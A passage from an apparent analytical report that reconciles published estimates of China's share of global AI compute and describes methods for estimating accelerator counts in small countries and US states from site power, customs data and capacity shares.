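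The other two published shares, about 10% from Epoch AI's import explorer and about 15% from the dataset by Pilz and colleagues, are for compute inside China. The 15% is a share of 16-bit performance. The same dataset has 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. China's share of that total is 11%, and would be slightly lower with the rest of the world included. The share also depends on which sites are included. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* also measured 16-bit performance, but found a Chinese share of 10.8% using 482 clusters from Epoch AI's database.

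The 10% needs a correction for its date. The United States received 72% of all compute since 2022 but 78% of what makers sold in the first half of 2026, according to the article on 蕃新聞. Sales were growing so fast that this half-year may account for almost 40% of everything sold since 2022. The US share up to the end of 2025 would then have been about 68%. If China's share fell in 2026 in proportion to that of other non-US countries, it was about 11% at the end of 2025.

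All four figures can now be compared as estimates of the compute hosted in China:

| Published share | What it measures | Adjustment | Hosted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Official purchases by Chinese owners, end of 2025 | Add Epoch AI's median for diversion | 8.5% |
| About 10% | Imports and domestic production since 2022 | Move the date back to the end of 2025 | About 11% |
| About 14% | Compute that Chinese companies can use | Remove rental abroad | 9% |
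| About 15% | Known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | Convert from 16-bit performance to H100e | At most 11% |

The published shares span about ten percentage points and the adjusted ones about two and a half, so differences in definition, date and unit account for roughly three quarters of the spread. The last row still refers to March 2025, and it is the least reliable because the dataset's coverage is low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds in its charts of the cluster data.

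An official figure falls near the bottom of the adjusted range. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that is 16-bit performance, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the world total. If it is 8-bit performance, it equals only 800,000 H100e, which is less than Chinese companies had officially bought, so the 16-bit reading is more plausible.

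The four adjusted estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk took its figures for legal purchases and Huawei from Epoch AI, and both groups used the same earlier work to estimate diversion. The import explorer's evidence is the most independent, and it implies about 2.3 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, compared with 1.7 to 1.8 million in the ownership and ChinaTalk estimates. Diversion could explain the difference if it totaled about 1 million H100e, which is above the median but well within the 290,000 to 1.6 million that Epoch AI considers likely.

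Researchers disagree about the amounts of diverted and rented compute. ChinaTalk's median for diverted accelerators is 452,000 H100e and Epoch AI's is 660,000, while the 1.5 GW that Nanos and colleagues reported in December 2026 implies a higher total at a later date. For rented compute, King's figure from press reports is 670,000 H100e and ChinaTalk's is 1,026,000. Adding the two lower estimates to 1.25 million H100e of official purchases and other domestic chips gives 2.4 million H100e of used compute, or 12% of the world's total. Adding the two higher estimates instead gives 2.9 million, or 15%. Better access to cloud providers' customer records would do the most to reduce this disagreement.

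Two estimates of a region's share can differ only because they use different world totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put global capacity at more than 15 million H100e when the database opened. Dividing ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e for China by 15 million instead of 20 million would raise China's share from 14% to 19%.

Estimates for 2026 will also depend on how analysts count the H200s that Crawford says are in Hong Kong warehouses. Those chips equal about a third of ChinaTalk's total for accelerators inside China.

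### A small country with a few sites

In a small country, the estimator can often count accelerators site by site. Suppose a country has a public supercomputer with 2,000 H100s and one commercial AI data centre with 20 MW of facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the commercial site has about 14 MW of IT power, enough for 10,000 H100s. The national total would be 12,000 H100e.

Dividing by a coverage rate makes little sense here. Using the global rate of 46% would add another 14,000 H100e, which assumes the country has a second large site that nobody has noticed. The estimator should instead look for such a site in permits, satellite images and grid connections. Errors also don't average out across so few sites. If the commercial site has GB200-generation accelerators instead of H100s, its capacity is about 17,000 H100e and the national total rises to 19,000.

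Customs data can be unusually clear in such a country because a large delivery stands out. If server imports are normally $20 million a month, 10,000 H100s in complete servers would add about $415 million. Filling the same site with GB200-generation accelerators would take fewer chips and cost about $350 million. The two values are too close to show which type arrived, but an increase of only $200 million would suggest that the building was half empty.

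The date of an estimate also matters more for a small region than for a large country, because one new site can suddenly multiply the region's total. An estimator should list each site with its opening date instead of applying a growth rate.

### A state or province

States and provinces have no customs border, so the first estimate has to divide the national total among them, commonly by power capacity. Tennessee had 1.1 GW of the 9.2 GW of US AI data-centre capacity in Xie and colleagues' inventory for 2024, or 12%. If 33 million H100e were operating worldwide at the end of September 2026 and 72% of them were in the United States, a 12% share would give Tennessee about 2.8 million.

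Site data give a figure half as large, about 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. Other sites in Tennessee could explain part of the gap, but the inventory's figure for the state already looked high, and capacity shares from 2024 are a poor guide because the country's compute has grown so much since. The site count is the better starting point for Tennessee because two well-studied campuses probably hold most of the state's accelerators.

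An estimate for Texas needs more scaling because Epoch AI's database includes 14 sites there but leaves out many smaller ones. The estimator can count the known campuses individually and use power capacity only to divide among states the national compute that no site survey has located. The state totals must add up to the national total, so any accelerators added to Texas must be subtracted from another state.
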